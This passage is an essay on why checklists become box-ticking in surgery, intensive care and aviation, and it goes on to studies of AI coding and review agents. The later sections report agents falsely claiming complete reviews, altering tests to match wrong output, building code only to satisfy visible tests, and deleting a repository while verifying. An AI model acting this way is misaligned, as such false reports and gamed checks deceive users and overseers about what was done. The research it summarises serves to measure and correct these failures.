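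The pilot hospital then put anaesthetists in charge of the sign-in and surgeons in charge of the time-out, while nurses kept the sign-out. It also replaced the paper form with a list on the wall. Two months later, Ong, Devcich and colleagues observed 111 operations and compared them with the earlier data (*A ‘paperless’ wall-mounted surgical safety checklist with migrated leadership can improve compliance*).

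| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Sign-out held | 22% | 84% |
| Sign-in items covered, when held | 60% | 92% |
| Time-out items covered, when held | 84% | 93% |
| At least two professions engaged at sign-in | 40% | 94% |
| All three professions engaged at time-out | 15% | 92% |
| All three professions engaged at sign-out | 9% | 25% |

These are large changes in what observers saw, and the time-out shows why engagement should be measured separately from whether a check took place. Teams held a time-out in 99% of operations both before and after surgeons began leading it, but beforehand it was rare for all three professions to take part. A surgeon who asks the questions can't ignore them, and doesn't need anyone's permission to make everyone stop.

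The sign-out improved less than one would think from the 84% figure, because all three professions took part in only a quarter of the sign-outs. Putting nurses in charge may have ensured that somebody did the sign-out without getting the others to stop and take part.

No other hospital served as a control, and after two months novelty could still explain some of the gain. The new leadership and the wall list were also introduced together, so their effects can't be separated. A large list lets everyone read the questions, and without a form the nurse has no boxes to fill in. *Writing's on the wall* (Cushley, Knight and colleagues, 2021) reports that teams at an English hospital trust were fully engaged every time after the trust introduced a new wall list. But the trust also changed the wording and timing of the checks, so the effect of the list can't be isolated there either.

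### A moment when people can listen

A checklist can fail because it comes when people are busy with something else. According to an article quoted in PPAHS's *Safety Checklists Hold Potential But Healthcare Industry Needs to Reexamine Fundamentals* (2016), airline crews see the checklist as making the flight easier, whereas the surgical time-out is separate from the work and feels like an extra task unless it clearly saves time later.

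Tully, Ng and colleagues, in *Improving the WHO Surgical Safety Checklist sign-out* (2021), looked for a better time to do the sign-out, the part of the checklist that teams most often skip. They measured how busy each person was at the end of seven operations in an Oxford hospital's vascular surgery department, focusing on the four minutes around each of three events, for a total of 28 minutes per event. Everyone was free for 3 of those 28 minutes around the nurses' count and for 2 around the patient's move to a trolley. Even around the final closure of the wound, the best of the three times, everyone was free for only 10 minutes, about a third of the total.

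The department moved the sign-out to just after the wound was closed, before anyone removed the sterile drapes. The circulating nurse now asked the surgeon the questions directly, and the surgeon had to repeat the answers aloud. Staff discussed and wrote down the patient's recovery plan separately, in the recovery room. An orthopaedic department in the same hospital group kept the old sign-out and served as a control.

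| Sign-outs in which | Vascular, before | Vascular, after | Orthopaedic, before | Orthopaedic, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The team completed the list | 23 of 34 (68%) | 29 of 34 (85%) | 48 of 76 (63%) | 30 of 41 (73%) |
| Everyone was present | 28 of 34 (82%) | 34 of 34 (100%) | 55 of 76 (72%) | 33 of 41 (80%) |
| People took an active part | 21 of 34 (62%) | 31 of 34 (91%) | 53 of 76 (70%) | 19 of 41 (46%) |

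Active participation rose by 29 percentage points in the department that changed its sign-out. In orthopaedics, teams completed the checklist more often in the second period, but active participation fell from 70% to 46%, so an audit of completion alone would have shown an improvement.

The orthopaedic figures also weaken the main result. Participation fell by 23 points in that department although it changed nothing, so a rise of 29 points in a small sample could partly reflect chance or changes in the observers. Several of the medical students observing dropped out during the first period, and observers agreed only moderately about what counted as active participation. Having the surgeon repeat answers may have mattered as much as the timing, because it makes it hard for the surgeon to stay passive.

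Other researchers had found that a sign-out after the wound is closed can suffer because senior surgeons have already left. A hospital that copied the Oxford timing might therefore get a worse sign-out unless it required the surgeon to stay. It would do better to find out when its own staff were free, as Oxford did.

### Watching the check, not the form

Brown and colleagues describe a hospital whose paper records showed perfect compliance when observers found only 3.5%. The hospital kept sending observers into its operating rooms, and observed compliance rose to 63% over four rounds of changes and five direct audits. Staff said the new process fitted easily into their work.

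When an observer watches the checks, staff can't avoid trouble by falsely ticking an item, because the observer knows the conversation never took place. Observers can also tell the hospital why staff skip an item, which a completed form doesn't show.

But the hospital also replaced the paper form with a reusable laminated one, ran an education campaign, coached staff and revised the process in response to their comments. Some of the increase may have lasted only while observers were in the room. The five audits can't show which of these changes helped, or whether teams would have kept improving without them.

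*Interventions to Improve Compliance to Surgical Safety Checklist Use* (Krstulović, Hrgović and colleagues, 2025) describes a hospital in Split, Croatia, that audited only the checklist forms. First the director wrote to remind staff that the checklist was compulsory. Four months later, the quality department met each head of department and head nurse, and four months after that it reviewed their completion rates with them.

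| Share of the form filled in | At the start | After the letter | After the meetings | After the review |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole form | 78.3% | 86.3% | 92.0% | 94.7% |
| Time-out | 79.0% | 84.3% | 92.6% | 96.4% |
| Sign-out | 70.2% | 75.1% | 81.6% | 87.7% |
| Names and signatures of staff | 70.7% | 100% | 99.7% | 100% |

Krstulović and colleagues conclude that such measures can change how surgical teams behave, but nobody observed the teams. The section that reached 100% completion after one letter was the one the coordinator could fill in without asking anyone a question. The hospital had also made the coordinator personally responsible for making sure the form was complete, and had cited the national law on medical records. Staff may well have begun to check more carefully, but the figures would have been the same if a nurse had filled in more boxes without doing so.

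Observers also have to look for the right things. In Swiss hospitals where colleagues observed one another and gave feedback, Fridrich (2022) found that the main weaknesses were the sign-out, visual checking of the items, and people who kept working during the checklist. An observer who only listened would miss the last two.

### How airlines learn about skipped checks

Airlines have two ways of finding out about lapses that leave no record. Pilots can report their own, and observers can watch ordinary flights.

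American pilots have been able to report mistakes to NASA since 1976. The FAA pays for the system but does not receive the reports directly, and NASA removes the names before sharing anything. If a pilot unintentionally breaks a rule and reports it within ten days, the FAA will normally not impose a penalty, unless the case involves an accident or a crime. Many airlines also run their own programmes, in which representatives of the airline, the pilots' union and the FAA review each report and agree on what to do.

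Under these arrangements, a pilot who admits a lapse is safer from punishment than one who hides it, which reverses the usual incentive. The reports can also reveal a fault in the procedure, as those about forgotten calls to the control tower did. Openness also helped Boeing, which learned of its false 787 test records because a worker told a manager.

However, pilots can't report lapses they didn't notice, such as answering a checklist item from habit. Airlines use line operations safety audits to look for these lapses. Researchers at the University of Texas developed the method with airlines in the 1990s. Trained observers sit in the jumpseat on normal flights, with the crew's permission, and record threats, errors and how the crew deals with them. They don't record names, and the airline agrees with the pilots' union beforehand not to discipline anyone for what the observers see. Without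 that promise, pilots would probably fly as they do in an examination, and the airline wouldn't learn how well they usually follow checklists.

Continental Airlines ran one of these audits in 1996, trained its pilots on the weaknesses it found, and ran another in 2000. In a 2002 manual from the International Civil Aviation Organization, the airline reported a sizeable improvement in the use of checklists and a 70% fall in approaches flown outside its limits for speed and descent. The company that made the changes also made this before-and-after comparison, with no other airline as a control, though the audits did measure observed performance.

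Collecting data helps only if someone looks for missing checks in it and discusses them with the pilots. The business jets in the NBAA's study all belonged to programmes that monitored flight data, yet their crews often skipped or cut short the control check.

### The Michigan intensive-care project

The best-known success of a medical checklist came from intensive care. Patients there often need a central line, a tube into a large vein that staff use to give drugs and take measurements. Bacteria can enter the blood along the tube, and the infection can be fatal.

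Peter Pronovost, an intensive-care doctor at Johns Hopkins, built his checklist from five precautions. Doctors should wash their hands, use full sterile clothing and drapes, clean the patient's skin with the antiseptic chlorhexidine, avoid the groin if possible, and remove lines the patient no longer needs. Intensive-care units across Michigan adopted these precautions in a project called Keystone.

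In their 2006 report in the *New England Journal of Medicine*, Pronovost and his colleagues used data from 103 units to measure infections per 1,000 catheter-days (a catheter-day is one patient with a catheter for one day). The average rate fell from 7.7 before the project to 1.4 after 16 to 18 months. The median fell from 2.7 to zero within three months, so at least half the units had no infections in that period. Using a statistical model, the researchers estimated the overall fall at 66%, less than the 82% implied by the two averages.

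The list was a small part of what the units did. The check was substantive because a nurse watched the doctor insert the line and could stop the procedure if the doctor missed a step, except in an emergency. The units also made the right procedure easier. Doctors at Johns Hopkins had been collecting supplies from eight places, according to PPAHS's *4 Keys for Implementing Patient Safety Checklists at Your Hospital* (2015), so the Michigan hospitals put everything on one cart. A doctor and a nurse led the work in each unit, and the units received regular reports of their own infection rates.

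Those reports made empty checks harder to keep up. If staff had ticked "hands washed" without washing them, the form would have looked the same, but the infections would probably have continued. Few surgical teams get such a signal, because the disasters their checklist guards against are rare.

Mary Dixon-Woods, a British social scientist, later worked with Pronovost and others to explain the project's success. *Explaining Michigan* (2011) argues that hospitals first joined partly because others were joining and they didn't want to be left behind. Regular meetings and calls then made the units a community whose members cared what the others thought. The project's leaders persuaded staff that infections were a problem they could solve together, when many had thought them unavoidable in intensive care. Infection data put pressure on units that lagged, and the leaders occasionally used firmer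 measures against those that failed to do their part.

This explanation is plausible, and it accounts for the speed of change better than the checklist itself does. But the researchers developed it after they knew the result, with help from the man who had designed the project, and they had no similar but unsuccessful project to compare with Michigan.

A national programme in England, called Matching Michigan, came close to providing that comparison. It ran from 2009 to 2011 and tried to repeat the Michigan result in almost every intensive-care unit in the country. The units joined in four groups at different times, so those still waiting served as a control. Julian Bion and colleagues reported in 2013 that infections in adult units fell from 3.7 to 1.48 per 1,000 catheter-days over 20 months, a drop of 60%.

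Infections were already falling before the training and did not fall any faster after it, so a simple before-and-after comparison would have made the training look highly successful. Infections acquired before patients reached intensive care fell at the same time, which a programme for intensive-care units was unlikely to have caused. Bion and colleagues concluded that most of the improvement was probably part of a wider decline in hospital infections.

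For *Explaining Matching Michigan* (2013), Dixon-Woods and another team visited a sample of the English units. They describe units that had already fought infection through earlier government campaigns and saw little new in this one. Many staff saw the programme as another demand from above, and it did not create the kind of community that had formed in Michigan. Few units changed very much. PPAHS quotes Dixon-Woods as saying that staff can come to see a checklist as one more "top-down, intrusive, imposed" initiative.

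The English result has two possible explanations, and both may be partly true. English units may have copied Michigan's technical measures without the relationships that made people carry them out. The Michigan project may also have benefited in part from a decline already under way, which its researchers could not have detected without a control group. The Michigan units started with a higher average rate and so had more to gain, while English staff had already adopted many of the precautions.

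Outcomes such as infection rates are harder to fake than ticked boxes, but they can also mislead, because they depend on how staff measure and record them. The English researchers found that units differed widely in how often they took blood samples, and a unit that takes fewer samples will find fewer infections. Dixon-Woods and her colleagues also found that units collected and classified their data differently, mostly because they interpreted the rules differently, not because they were trying to look good.

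Buissonniere's *Checking In on the Checklist*, a history written for two organisations that promote the surgical checklist, reports that WHO's team studied Pronovost's checklist from the Michigan project as a model for its own and consulted Boorman of Boeing. Many hospitals then received the WHO list without the nurse's authority to stop the work or regular figures on their own results.

### What came bundled together

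Nobody has tested most of these conditions separately. South Carolina and Brown's hospital both combined explanation, local adaptation and coaching, and Brown's hospital also used repeated observation. The Veterans Affairs hospitals combined team training with briefings and a year of coaching. Auckland introduced the new leaders and the wall list together, and Oxford introduced the check's new timing together with the surgeon's repeated answers. Michigan combined nearly all of the conditions. The airlines' audits also can't be separated from the promise not to punish pilots, because pilots would be unlikely to accept the observers without it.

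Almost all of these cases had committed leadership, and its effect is the hardest to isolate. Committed managers who send observers or rearrange the work probably also do other things that make staff more careful. To separate the effects, a hospital group could introduce the same checklist everywhere and choose at random which hospitals also receive coaching, observers or new leaders for each part of the checklist. Researchers would then have to watch operations to see whether staff really did the checks.

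The ratings in the table refer to evidence that a condition makes checks more substantive or improves outcomes, not to how much it raises recorded compliance.

| Condition | Field | Strength of evidence | Likely mechanism |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leaders explain why and show how | Surgery | Weak: interviews at five hospitals | Staff know what each question is meant to catch |
| Voluntary adoption, local adaptation and coaching | Surgery | Moderate: deaths fell compared with other hospitals, but the hospitals selected themselves | Staff accept the list, and coaches notice when it becomes a recital |
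| Team training | Surgery | Moderate: deaths fell faster than in waiting hospitals, but from a higher starting point | Junior staff find it easier to challenge an answer |
| Each profession leads a part | Surgery | Weak to moderate: large observed gains, no control group | The leader has to take part and can make colleagues stop |
| A moment that suits the work | Surgery | Weak: one small study with an unstable control group | People are free to listen and answer |
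| Repeated direct observation with feedback | Surgery | Weak to moderate: a large observed gain, no control group | A tick no longer hides a missing check |
| A watching nurse who can stop the work, and regular infection figures | Intensive care | Mixed: a large fall in Michigan, no clear effect in England | Someone sees the work itself, and empty checks show up in the results |
| Reporting without punishment | Airlines | Weak: long use, no controlled comparison | Admitting a lapse is safer than hiding it |
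| Routine line audits | Airlines | Weak: one airline's own before-and-after figures | The airline sees ordinary habits and can retrain crews |

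## Do AI agents tick boxes?

AI agents fail in the same three ways as people: they report checks they never made, run checks that could hardly have failed, and carefully test the wrong thing. Researchers can study these failures more easily in agents because the harness can keep a transcript of every command and result. Comparing an agent's report with its transcript is like comparing a surgical checklist with video of the operation, except that every agent run can have a transcript.

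### Reviews of unopened files

Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*, gave 12 models five jobs that involved reviewing a set of files, and asked the agents to report how they had scoped their reviews. One job was to decide whether a payments service was ready for release. Others were to audit the security of a billing service and to vet a collection of mathematical proofs. All the files fitted within the amount of text the model could handle at once, and nobody pressured the agents to lie.

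The researchers counted a file as opened if the agent saw even one line that appeared in no other file. By this lenient rule, agents still left at least one file unopened in 774 of 1,140 runs (67.9%). The agents admitted this in only 19.6% of those runs.

| Model | Runs with unopened files | Of these, claimed a complete review | Of these, did not mention the gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 61 of 100 | 59.0% | 0% |
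| Claude Fable 5 | 53 of 100 | 73.6% | 1.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 75 of 100 | 64.0% | 18.7% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 59 of 100 | 57.6% | 37.3% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 82 of 100 | 34.1% | 56.1% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 78 of 100 | 56.4% | 39.7% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 40 of 40 | 55.0% | 30.0% |
| Grok 4.6 | 82 of 100 | 9.8% | 65.9% |
| GLM-5.3 | 60 of 100 | 51.7% | 13.3% |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 60 of 100 | 58.3% | 8.3% |
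| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 67 of 100 | 62.7% | 22.4% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 57 of 100 | 73.7% | 8.8% |
| All | 774 of 1,140 | 52.8% | 27.5% |

The researchers had planted defects in the files. Agents that falsely claimed a complete review missed 58.2% of them, compared with 32.4% for agents that had opened every file. Agents that admitted an incomplete review missed even more, 76.8%, but their readers at least knew that more checking was needed. In the same way, a nurse who leaves a box blank lets her hospital know that a check may not have been done.

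These rates apply to demanding reviews. The researchers built large sets of files and spread the evidence across them, partly because simpler sets did not reliably produce the behaviour.

### False reports in everyday work

Yang and colleagues examined 435 reports that agents wrote for developers in real programming sessions, and found at least one false or unsupported claim in 162 of them (37.2%). Invented checks seem to be a small part of the problem. The researchers sorted 339 claims that agents admitted were wrong or unsupported after a developer challenged them. Only 21 (6.2%) misreported the outcome of a check, and 13 (3.8%) misreported what the agent had done or when. Most (69.3%) overstated what the work had achieved, sometimes alongside real edits and tests that had passed. This sample may understate invented checks, because a developer is more likely to notice a broken feature than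 a test that never ran.

*How Coding Agents Fail Their Users* (Tang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) looked at 20,574 sessions and found 16,118 episodes in which a developer corrected an agent or objected to what it had done. Agents had misreported their own work in 22.6% of these. Such episodes became less common over time, but the share involving misreporting grew.

*Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* gives a much lower figure. It found severe "overselling", such as saying that unfinished work is done, in 1.8% of 4,788 sessions from the collection that Yang and colleagues used, and in 0.1% of 3,627 sessions from another source. The results are compatible because Yang and colleagues counted any unfaithful claim, however minor. Small false claims appear to be common, while serious ones appear to be rare.

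*Markdown Is Not a Firewall* (2026) studied four coding agents. Two of them, Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex, ran the tests before their final message in all 288 steps whose commands the author could read. The study still confirmed 13 exaggerated claims. In one, Codex began its message by saying it had implemented both requested functions, then added that its own tests were failing because a package was missing.

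An agent can also claim success when its tests never started. *When Passing Checks Do Not Establish Completion* (Gao, 2026) describes how Devstral Small 2, a small open model, tried to fix a fault in Django, a framework for building websites. Its edit broke a function that the test program needed to start, so neither requested test suite ran, but the agent reported the fault as fixed. Qwen3-Coder-30B, another small open model, prevented the tests from running in three attempts at the same repair, but did not claim success in any of them.

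Agents' admissions of failure seem more reliable than their claims of success. *AgentSWE* compared agents' final reports with the records of their work on two kinds of task. The records contradicted nine reports, all of which claimed that the work was complete, and none of the 21 reports that admitted failure or partial completion.

AI developers acknowledge the problem in their system cards, the documents they publish about a new model's abilities and risks. According to Smyth and colleagues, Anthropic measures "false completion claims" in its cards for the Claude 5 models, and OpenAI lists "overclaiming success" among the misbehaviours seen in coding work in its card for GPT-5.6. Anthropic also reports that Mythos 5.1 is less honest under pressure than recent Claude models and more often follows instructions to make claims it knows to be false.

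Agents that do other kinds of work also break required procedures while reaching the right result. *Beyond Task Completion* (Cao, Driouich and Thomas, 2026) tested GPT-5, Kimi K2 Thinking and Mistral Large 3 as customer service agents for a simulated airline and shop. Between 27% and 78% of the cases the benchmark scored as successes involved a violation, such as breaking a company rule or claiming an action the agent had not taken. These figures include lapses other than skipped checks, such as ignoring a customer's preference. GPT-5 also judged the transcripts, including its own.

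### Tests that could hardly fail

A developer can run a test and report a pass without reading the output. An agent in one of Yang and colleagues' cases did almost the same thing. It ran Biome, a program that looks for errors and bad formatting in code, but kept only the output lines containing the word "Checked". It then announced "All clean." The line it had kept showed that Biome had examined 236 files, but not whether Biome had found any problems. A later check found a formatting error.

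Agents can also repeat an answer they have not examined, as the second nurse does in a primed check. Many agents hand parts of a job to subagents, which are further copies of a model working under their direction. Smyth and colleagues note that Anthropic concedes in its card for Claude Opus 5 that the model can pass on subagents' claims without verifying them. In another 1,200 runs with six models, the researchers required agents to use subagents in half and forbade it in the rest. Agents that had to delegate were more likely to open every file. But when their reviews were still incomplete, they concealed the gap in 83% to 100% of their reports, depending on the model.

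The most detailed evidence about the quality of agents' own tests comes from engineering. In *Scientific Coding with Large Language Models*, Hamdi, Shor and Lejeune (2026) asked agents to write programs for finite element analysis, in which engineers divide an object into many small pieces to calculate how it bends or moves. Six models attempted 17 tasks five times in each of two harnesses. The models were DeepSeek V4 Flash, GLM-5.2, Kimi K3, Claude Opus 5, GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-5.6 Luna.

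The agents could run and test their programs before submitting them. In 1,020 attempts, they submitted 926 programs, of which 249 failed the researchers' independent tests. The researchers then looked for weaknesses in the agents' own checks of those 249 programs. A single submission could have several weaknesses.

| Weakness in the agent's checks | Failed submissions | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Tested too narrow a range of cases | 182 (73.1%) | GPT-5.6 Sol tested its program only on a perfect cube. The program failed on a distorted shape. |
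| Relied on general properties | 175 (70.3%) | GLM-5.2 took the symmetry of a matrix, among other things, as confirmation that its method was right. |
| Made the same mistake in the test and the program | 71 (28.5%) | Kimi K3 misinterpreted a material property and used the same misinterpretation to work out the expected answers. |
| Changed the test to fit the result | 30 (12.0%) | Kimi K3 replaced a correct expected answer with a calculation that matched its wrong output. |
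| Changed the program after testing it | 15 (6.0%) | GPT-5.6 Luna altered a formula after its tests had passed. The new version gave impossible negative values. |
| Accepted almost any answer | 11 (4.4%) | GPT-5.6 Luna allowed an error larger than the correct answer. |

A test that accepts almost any answer is like the checklist response "set", which fits every position of the switch. Numerical tests must allow a small error because computers round numbers. But if the correct movement is 1 millimetre and the test allows an error of 2 millimetres, a program that always returns zero will pass. GPT-5.6 Luna's test had this fault, and the program that passed it failed all six independent checks.

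If an agent works out a test's expected answer from the same mistaken assumption built into the program, the test will pass however often the agent runs it. Two nurses who read the same wrong label have the same problem. Changing the test to fit the program's result is worse, because the test had caught the error and the agent ignored it.

In the 15 cases where the agent changed the program after testing, it had made a real check, but of an earlier version than the one it submitted. Fourteen of these came from one harness, which accepted a submission only if the last program the agent had run finished without an error, but did not confirm that this was the program being submitted. Like the hospital software that won't accept a blank box, the harness only enforced something close to the check.

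The percentages describe only failed submissions. Hamdi and colleagues did not analyse the 677 correct ones in the same way, so we can't tell how many of those agents had also tested only a cube and been lucky. Three AI models classified the 249 cases. They agreed completely on 104, and a fourth model decided the rest.

### A flush that never happens

In the two most common weaknesses in the table, the tests ran properly but checked too little. Another of Gao's Django repairs shows that a test can also seem to check exactly the right thing and still miss it.

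Programs often send text out in batches, so a programmer who wants a message to appear immediately calls "flush". Django sends some of its output through a wrapper, a layer of code around the real output stream, and calling flush on the wrapper did nothing. The fix was supposed to make the wrapper pass the call on to the stream.

Django's official test for the repair has four steps:

1. Write "Working..." to the wrapper.
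2. Call flush on the wrapper.
3. Write "OK" to the wrapper.
4. Confirm that the underlying stream has been flushed.

Qwen3-Coder-30B added a flush to the write operation and left the flush operation as it was. The writes in steps 1 and 3 then flushed the stream, so step 4 passed even though step 2 still did nothing. The agent reported the fault as fixed.

To expose this, Gao wrote some text, erased the record of earlier flushes, and then called flush. With Qwen's repair, no flush reached the stream. Django's official repair and Devstral's both passed. Qwen's repair also crashed on outputs that accept text but have no flush operation, which the original code had handled.

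Another gap in the official test is that it still passes if step 2 is deleted from the correct repair. Python apparently flushes a stream automatically when it discards the wrapper, and the test doesn't check what caused the flush.

Qwen's claim of success was reasonable, given that the official test had passed. Qwen was more like the pilot who looks at the flap lever than the one who answers while watching the taxiway. The example can't show how often this happens. Gao's study includes 118 repair attempts on 31 tasks, but this result comes from one fault, for which Qwen produced the same repair twice.

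### A perfect score without the library

Ma and colleagues used their data-table experiment to study whether agents try to pass tests at the expense of the task. They gave GitHub's Copilot agent, running either Claude Opus 4.7 or GPT-5.5, a working on-screen table written for one programming framework. The agent had to rebuild it for another framework as a reusable library. The researchers scored the result with 222 tests of how the table behaved on screen.

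Each model did the task nine times. In three runs, it had no access to the tests. In another three, it could run the tests and see which failed, but not read their code, and its instructions described them as "a development aid, not as the goal". In the other three, the researchers removed that warning and some other guidance. The written task, including the requirement for a reusable library, was the same every time.

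| | No access to the tests | Tests with the warning | Tests without the warning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7: tests passed | 177, 165, 189 | 222, 222, 222 | 222, 222, 222 |
| Claude Opus 4.7: runs that bypassed the library | 0 of 3 | 0 of 3 | 2 of 3 |
| GPT-5.5: tests passed | 148, 166, 173 | 221, 222, 161 | 222, 221, 221 |
| GPT-5.5: runs that bypassed the library | 0 of 3 | 2 of 3 | 3 of 3 |

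The agents built real libraries without the tests, but many behaviours were missing. Nearly every run with access to the tests scored 221 or 222. The exception scored 161, and in that run GPT-5.5 never used the tests it had been given. But in seven of the 12 runs with access to the tests, at least one important behaviour worked only on the demonstration page. The library either had no code for it or had code that the page never used.

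The tests had to run on a demonstration page, because a table does nothing visible until a page displays it. They would all have passed whether the behaviour was implemented in the library or written directly into the page.

The researchers exposed this with 15 no-op ("no operation") tests, in which they disabled part of a library and ran the tests again, as they did with column resizing. Twelve of these disabled library code that appeared to be unused, and no tests failed in the rerun. The other three disabled code that the demonstration pages used, and between 7 and 15 tests failed each time.

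The agents' closing reports did not mention the problem. In one run, GPT-5.5 reported that it had implemented "standalone table primitives, sorting, selection, resizing". It had delivered only one 1,758-line file containing the demonstration page, with no library. In another run, it declared the component library complete, although the library could only draw the table and had no code for selecting, sorting or resizing. Early in that run, it had written that it would "implement only the behavior the harness can observe".

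Claude Opus 4.7 did better but also neglected what the tests didn't measure. It wrote 10 or 11 test files of its own in each run without access to the 222 tests, but none in the six runs with access.

Access to the tests did help. Four of Claude's six runs with them produced a library that was both real and perfect by the researchers' measure. Agents didn't check well when left alone, either. In one run without the tests, Claude considered trying the table in a browser, decided that its own smaller tests "cover the logic", and delivered a library that failed 33 of the 222 tests.

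The experiment used only one task, with three runs in each condition, so the warning's apparent benefit for Claude may be due to chance. The results show that agents can work towards a task's visible test instead of its purpose, but not how often they do.

### Similar failures, different causes

People and agents can both neglect the work itself in favour of the part that somebody measures. A nurse whose manager sees only the form learns to leave no blanks, and an agent that sees only test results may write code just to pass the tests. This can happen even when the measure is reasonable. The questions on the surgical checklist are sensible, and Ma and colleagues' tests checked behaviour that users would want.

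The causes must differ between pilots and agents, though. Pilots stop looking at a switch after years of flights on which it was set correctly, and they skip items when they are hurried or interrupted. Agents don't get tired or bored, and they have no personal reason to finish early. Smyth and colleagues' agents left files unopened in a single job that was well within their capacity.

Training is the most likely explanation. Developers train models partly by scoring their attempts at tasks and reinforcing whatever scored well. Smyth and colleagues suggest two ways this could teach a model to exaggerate. The grader may see only the report and reward a convincing one whether or not the model did the work. Admitting that a review was incomplete might even score worse than falsely claiming to have finished it. Or the training tasks may have been so easy that the model always did what it reported.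 Training would then never have taught it not to claim work it hadn't done, and that would begin to matter only on longer, more tedious jobs.

Smyth and colleagues did not test either explanation. The best support comes from OpenAI, which blamed false claims by an earlier model, o3, on graders that had rewarded attempts that only looked successful. OpenAI says it reduced such claims by training on impossible tasks and rewarding models for admitting failure. The later GPT-5.6 models still claimed the review was complete or hid the omission in 93.6% of their incomplete reviews. Training on impossible tasks may not teach a model to admit that it left a feasible task unfinished.

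A model may also have a general tendency to cut corners. *Why do models task game*, which mainly studied DeepSeek V4 Pro, found that rates of corner-cutting were correlated across tasks. The paper only tentatively attributes this to a general tendency, because the developer's priorities could also produce the pattern. Similarly, among the airline crews Berman watched, those with many deviations before takeoff tended to have many afterwards.

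Training can even make an agent seem hurried. Smyth and colleagues cite experiments in which agents trained on short tasks stopped early even when they had more time. Such an agent may skip the last 20 files because of how it was trained, even if it has no deadline.

Finally, some empty checks come from a lack of skill. Hamdi and colleagues separately asked 15 models to write programs and to write tests that would accept a correct program and reject faulty ones. Claude Fable 5.1 had the highest share of correct programs, 87.1%, but only 49.9% of its tests worked. GPT-6 Astra scored about 82% on both. An agent that can't write a good test may run all its checks, report them accurately and still submit a faulty program.

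## Which of these conditions work for AI agents?

Some conditions that helped surgical teams and airline crews depend on things an agent also has, such as instructions, a time to check and a second checker. Others depend on how people feel about their work and each other. The broadest evidence on agents comes from Zhang and colleagues, who compared 17 ways of getting an agent's work checked. They gave seven models about 30 tasks from each of two benchmarks and ran each task three times per model. In Terminal-Bench, the agent works at a command line, for example to set up a web server. In SWE-bench Verified, it fixes bugs in real software projects. Without added checking, agents solved 55.1% of the Terminal-Bench tasks and 70.9% of the SWE-bench tasks.

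### Four layers of checking

The 17 designs belong to four layers. The first is an initial instruction to run the finished work as a user would, read the output and fix whatever is wrong. The second is a reminder with similar advice, sent once the agent has edited a file. The third is a completion gate, which sends the agent back to work when it tries to finish. The fourth is independent review, in which a separate model called the critic examines the work before the harness accepts it. The critic can run the work but may not change it. The agent then receives any objections and has one chance to fix the work.

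The table gives the change in percentage points for the designs in each layer. A cost of 1.25 means the design costs 25% more than the same agent with no added checking.

| Layer | Terminal-Bench | Cost | SWE-bench | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Initial instruction (2 designs) | +1.2 to +3.3 | 1.03 to 1.08 | −1.1 to +3.9 | 0.93 to 0.94 |
| Reminders (3) | +3.5 to +5.4 | 0.90 to 1.12 | −0.3 to +3.6 | 0.85 to 0.89 |
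| Completion gates (8) | +0.7 to +6.0 | up to 1.76 | −0.5 to +6.2 | up to 1.56 |
| Independent review (4) | +5.9 to +9.5 | 1.13 to 1.25 | +3.9 to +6.6 | 1.00 to 1.04 |

These averages combine very different results from individual models. When the researchers added the instruction to the user's request, Kimi K2.7 Code's score fell 8.3 points on Terminal-Bench, while MiniMax M2.5's rose 8.0 points on SWE-bench.

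### Telling and reminding

Hospitals had more success with the checklist when leaders explained why they wanted it and showed staff how to use it. The nearest equivalent for an agent is an initial instruction, which helped only a little. Zhang and colleagues' instruction included a reason of sorts, that rereading code without spotting a fault is not evidence. But they didn't test the instruction without that reason, so their results can't show whether explaining helps.

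Agents given no reminders seldom tested their work between edits. On Terminal-Bench, only 6.2% to 13.6% of file-editing turns, depending on the model, were followed by a recognised checking command before the next edit or the end of the run. Some agents may sensibly have made several edits before testing. When the harness sent a reminder after each edit, agents ran a recognised check within two turns 58% to 72% of the time. The two measures cover different periods, but the reminders very probably led to many more checks.

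The extra checks did not improve the results nearly as much. This type of reminder raised the success rate by 5.4 points on Terminal-Bench and lowered it slightly on SWE-bench. Some agents checked the wrong thing. Kimi confirmed that a document compiled, but it overlooked word substitutions that the task did not allow. DeepSeek V4 Flash confirmed that a database query gave the right answer but not that it ran fast enough.

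Unlike asking an anaesthetist about the antibiotic, checking software can also damage the thing being checked. When Qwen3.7-Max was instructed to verify its work, it deleted a code repository to prepare for another test. This removed the script that published the repository's contents, and the agent failed a task it had passed without the instruction.

Timing matters for agents too, because they can run out of time, whereas operating room staff can be called away at the end of a job. Zhang and colleagues tried two of their completion gates in a version that also stepped in once the agent had used 80% of its time. With this change, one gate gained 6.0 points on Terminal-Bench and 6.2 on SWE-bench, compared with 2.1 and 4.1 without it. In another run, a critic correctly found a fault, but the 45-minute limit ended the job before the agent had repaired it.

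### Rejecting work that nobody checked

When an agent tried to finish, the harness reported that an automated check had found the task incomplete. No check had run, and every agent that reached the gate got the same message. Agents then typically worked for another 12 to 19 steps and changed files in 86% to 96% of cases, depending on the model. When the harness only prompted them to inspect their changes, they typically took 4 to 6 steps and changed files in 38% to 66% of cases.

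The bluff gets more work out of an agent that has stopped too soon, as a manager might by returning every report unread. But it gives the agent no information about what is wrong, and many of the changes were probably to work that was already correct. It also costs about 1.5 to 1.8 times as much as usual. Zhang and colleagues advise against asking agents to recheck their own work at the end.

### A separate critic

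Independent review was the only layer where every design raised the average on both benchmarks. In one task, MiniMax had to write a pattern to find dates in log lines containing an internet address. The agent tested its pattern and declared it finished. The critic then tried a line with the date before the address. The pattern missed the date, and the agent fixed the pattern. In a run without a critic, the same model tested its own work and still failed the task.

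The critic was always Qwen3.7-Plus, which costs less to run than six of the seven models it reviewed. Its contribution therefore probably came more from checking again with new tests than from greater ability.

Zhang and colleagues also asked people who didn't know how the agents had checked their work to compare games, charts and other visual output. The share who preferred the reviewed version was 13.2 to 23.8 percentage points higher than the share who preferred the original. For the designs they tried from the other three layers, the difference was at most 2.7 points.

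The four review designs partly test whether the critic should know the agent's own account. Some critics saw only the task and the changed files, while others also saw the full record of the agent's work. The researchers told "task-first" critics to start from the requirements, and "claim-guided" critics to look for the agent's claims and try to disprove each one.

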